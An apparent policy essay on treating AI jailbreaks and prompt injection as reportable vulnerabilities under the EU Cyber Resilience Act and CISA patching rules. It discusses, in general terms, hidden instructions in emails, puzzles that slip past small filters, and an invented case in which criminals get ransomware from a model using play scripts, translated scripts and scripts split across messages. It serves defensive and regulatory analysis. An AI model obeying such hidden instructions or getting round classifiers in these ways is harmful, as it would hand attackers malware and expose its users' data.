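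C_Π(T_Π, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

There is a true statement that the checker cannot verify, whatever proof it receives. Theorem 3 is the same claim for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many algorithms are n bits or shorter, but there are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true for some x. An algorithm could search through all the blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x. This algorithm needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it found an accepted proof, it would output a prompt that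 no algorithm that short can output, which is a contradiction. So for large n, the checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even where the statement is true.

Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The unverifiable truth in the proof is about the length of algorithms, and a classifier doesn't need to verify it to block an adversarial prompt. For example, a policy that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would stop every jailbreak even though the theorem would still apply to it.

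Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. People can disguise a request in endless ways, and no organisation could test every prompt that a modern model can accept. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and that updating a policy makes attacks harder because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. That is a good reason to keep repairing a safeguard even if nobody can perfect it.

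The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is similarly pessimistic about prompt injection. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the problem may never be fully mitigated. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that an attacker can trick them into misusing access that the attacker doesn't have. Blocking known phrases won't solve this, since there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

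David C's main advice is to use ordinary software to limit what a tricked model can do. For example, when an assistant reads a stranger's email, its privileges could drop to those of the stranger. It then couldn't forward the company's contracts, even if it obeyed a hidden instruction to do so. The model would still have the flaw, but attackers could no longer exploit it that way. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

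Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that attackers can hide instructions in puzzles that the main model can decode but a small filter can't. A filter as powerful as the main model would avoid this weakness but make every request slower and more expensive.

Fast repairs against known techniques are still possible. Fable 5's new classifier was ready within three weeks and almost completely stopped the technique in Amazon's report. But its success rate against that technique is weak evidence of how well it would work against the next one.

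### Models that anyone can download

Most of the repairs in the table aren't available for an open-weight model. The developer can't withdraw the copies people run themselves, add a classifier to them or ban the people running them. It can publish retrained weights, but anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file.

New weights do help when an outsider attacks a model that a company runs for its customers, because the company wants the repair and can install the new weights or add a filter. The CRA's definition could cover this attack, unlike one on the attacker's own copy. The developer would probably learn of the attack from the company, and the 24-hour deadline would start once the developer had assessed the evidence. Publishing new weights or advice on filters could then start the 14-day deadline for the final report, even if most people were still using the old version.

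The law firm Lewis Silkin says manufacturers of regularly updated software may stop repairing earlier versions once users can upgrade for free and without other costs, such as buying new hardware. If a new model needs a more powerful computer than the old one, the developer might have to keep repairing the old model. Addleshaw Goddard says the duty to report continues after support ends, so a developer could have to report attacks on a model it no longer has to repair.

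### Reporting a flaw that is still open

An early report is most useful when people can protect themselves before a fix exists. If attackers are hijacking an email assistant, companies can disconnect it from their mailboxes the same day. A jailbreak's victims often don't use the model, so they have nothing to disconnect. The authorities could still warn them about the malware or scams that attackers created with the jailbreak.

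The objection to early reporting is that it collects descriptions of unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that a leak would give attackers a "shopping list". Even a report's title could reveal a jailbreak as short as "fix this code".

The notification only has to describe "the general nature of the exploit", so the developer could leave out the prompt and write, for example, "a role-play that gets past the malware classifier". The CRA also requires strict security and need-to-know sharing for information about vulnerabilities that have no corrective or mitigating measure. With these limits, early reporting seems clearly worthwhile for flaws that customers can guard against. The benefit is smaller for jailbreaks, and the developer should include as little detail as the law allows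 until it has a mitigation.

Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If the flaw is a jailbreak, "all users" includes the people exploiting it. The Commission's draft guidance allows a manufacturer to give detailed information only to the customers concerned and to disclose more once it has dealt with the flaw.

### When a CSIRT may hold a report back

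The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it on without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when it may wait. The CSIRT must find that the risks of passing the report on outweigh the benefits, and that restrictions on handling it wouldn't be enough. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

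- the manufacturer expects an effective mitigation within 72 hours
- the report contains enough information to create an exploit
- the CSIRT can share enough of the report for its counterparts to take adequate precautions
- the CSIRT is acting as an intermediary between the manufacturer and whoever found the flaw

The CSIRT can also wait if it doubts that a counterpart can keep the information confidential, or if an attack on the platform has put confidentiality at risk.

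A jailbreak report that includes a working prompt is a strong example of the second condition, since anyone with an account could copy the prompt. But the delay must end once an effective mitigation is available. If a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts counts as effective, the CSIRT has to pass on the full report even though the prompt still works about once in a hundred tries. The developer therefore has another reason to leave the prompt out.

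The 72-hour condition is riskier for model flaws than for ordinary bugs. If the developer promises a mitigation and misses the deadline, the CSIRT has to pass the report on. A developer that expects to spend weeks retraining its model therefore shouldn't rely on this condition.

These delays don't apply to ENISA, although cyberresilienceact.eu's article on the regulation suggests that they do. The CRA limits what ENISA initially receives to a general description only in "particularly exceptional circumstances", such as when sharing the details would create an imminent high risk. The manufacturer can ask for this limit in its 72-hour notification, and the CSIRT decides, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026).

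### Three days to repair

The CRA sets deadlines for reporting flaws, while CISA's Directive 26-04 sets deadlines for fixing them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that US federal agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria, including known exploitation and the control an attacker gains. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had this three-day deadline, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade.

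The directive gave agencies 60 days to update their processes for common vulnerabilities. They have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, to start meeting the repair deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for adopting new rules that match the directive. A developer that sells a hosted model to federal agencies may have to follow those rules.

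A three-day deadline is hard to meet even for ordinary software. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

Jailbreaks are unlikely to fall under the three-day rule, because the rule depends partly on the KEV catalogue, which requires a CVE identifier and guidance on mitigation. If a regulator wrote a similar rule for model flaws, it could require some mitigation within three days and allow longer for retraining. A developer can ban accounts or change the model's instructions within three days, but probably can't train and test a good classifier.

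The directive's rule on past break-ins would suit model flaws better. In certain cases, CISA requires an agency to check whether an attacker got in before it installed the patch. A developer that adds a classifier should likewise search its logs for earlier uses of the jailbreak, because the classifier doesn't help people whom criminals have already harmed.

### A jailbreak that keeps coming back

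In this invented case, criminals disguise requests for ransomware as a play script. The hosted model reaches EU customers through an app that the CRA covers. The developer treats the jailbreak as reportable, although it is doubtful whether the CRA's definition covers jailbreaks.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Successes in tests | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | A security firm warns that criminals are selling the prompt | 20 of 50 | None yet |
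| 4 May, 10:00 | Logs show a customer using it for extortion, so the developer is now aware. It bans the account | Not retested | Early warning by 10:00 on 5 May, notification by 10:00 on 7 May |
| 6 May | The developer changes the model's instructions | 15 of 100 | Final report by 20 May, if this counts as mitigation |
| 13 May | It adds a classifier | 2 of 400 | Final report by 27 May at the latest |
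| 14 June | Criminals return with a translated script, and the developer finds out the same day | 30 of 100 | On a cautious reading, a new early warning by 15 June and notification by 17 June |
| 28 June | The developer retrains the classifier on many languages | 0 of 600 | Another final report by 12 July |
| 1 September | A new version of the model replaces the old one, behind the same classifier | 0 of 600 | None |
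| 20 September | Criminals split the script across several messages, and the developer finds out the same day | 25 of 100 | On a cautious reading, a new early warning by 21 September and notification by 23 September |
| 4 October | A new classifier reads whole conversations | 0 of 900, using all three kinds of script | Another final report by 18 October |

Article 14 doesn't specify whether a returning technique starts a new set of deadlines. A developer that counts flaws by safeguard could argue that the translated script exploits the flaw it already reported, because the same classifier failed. It should still tell the authorities promptly, since its final report may have led them to think the flaw was under control.

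If the developer closed cases by version, it would close this one on 1 September, when it retires the old model, even though criminals get ransomware from the new model nineteen days later. Closing by version works for PHP because a patch removes the faulty code, but a new model can have the same weaknesses as the old one and use the same classifier.

The developer could instead close the case when it is 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The test on 13 May doesn't meet that standard. Two successes in 400 tries is only 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. About 300 tries without a success would be enough, so the test on 28 June passes easily. But the result applies only to the kinds of script tested, none of which was split across several messages. Repeating the same six scripts for 600 tries also provides much less evidence than trying 600 different scripts.

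A third option is to wait for the attacks to stop. If the developer closes the case after 30 days without a known successful attack, counting from the latest repair, it closes on 12 June, two days before the criminals return. It closes again on 28 July, and they return in September. With a 90-day rule, the case stays open until 2 January 2028, assuming no more attacks succeed. But how reassuring an absence of known attacks is depends on how well the developer can detect them. If it has an independent 50% chance of detecting each successful attack, it has about a 6% chance of missing four out of four.

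Before closing the case, the developer should probably require a low measured success rate on every version still in use and 90 days without a known successful attack. Its testers should also try new variations of the criminals' prompts, because the criminals might change them. By this standard, the case could close on 2 January. If the script works again in March, the developer should reopen the old record instead of starting a new one.
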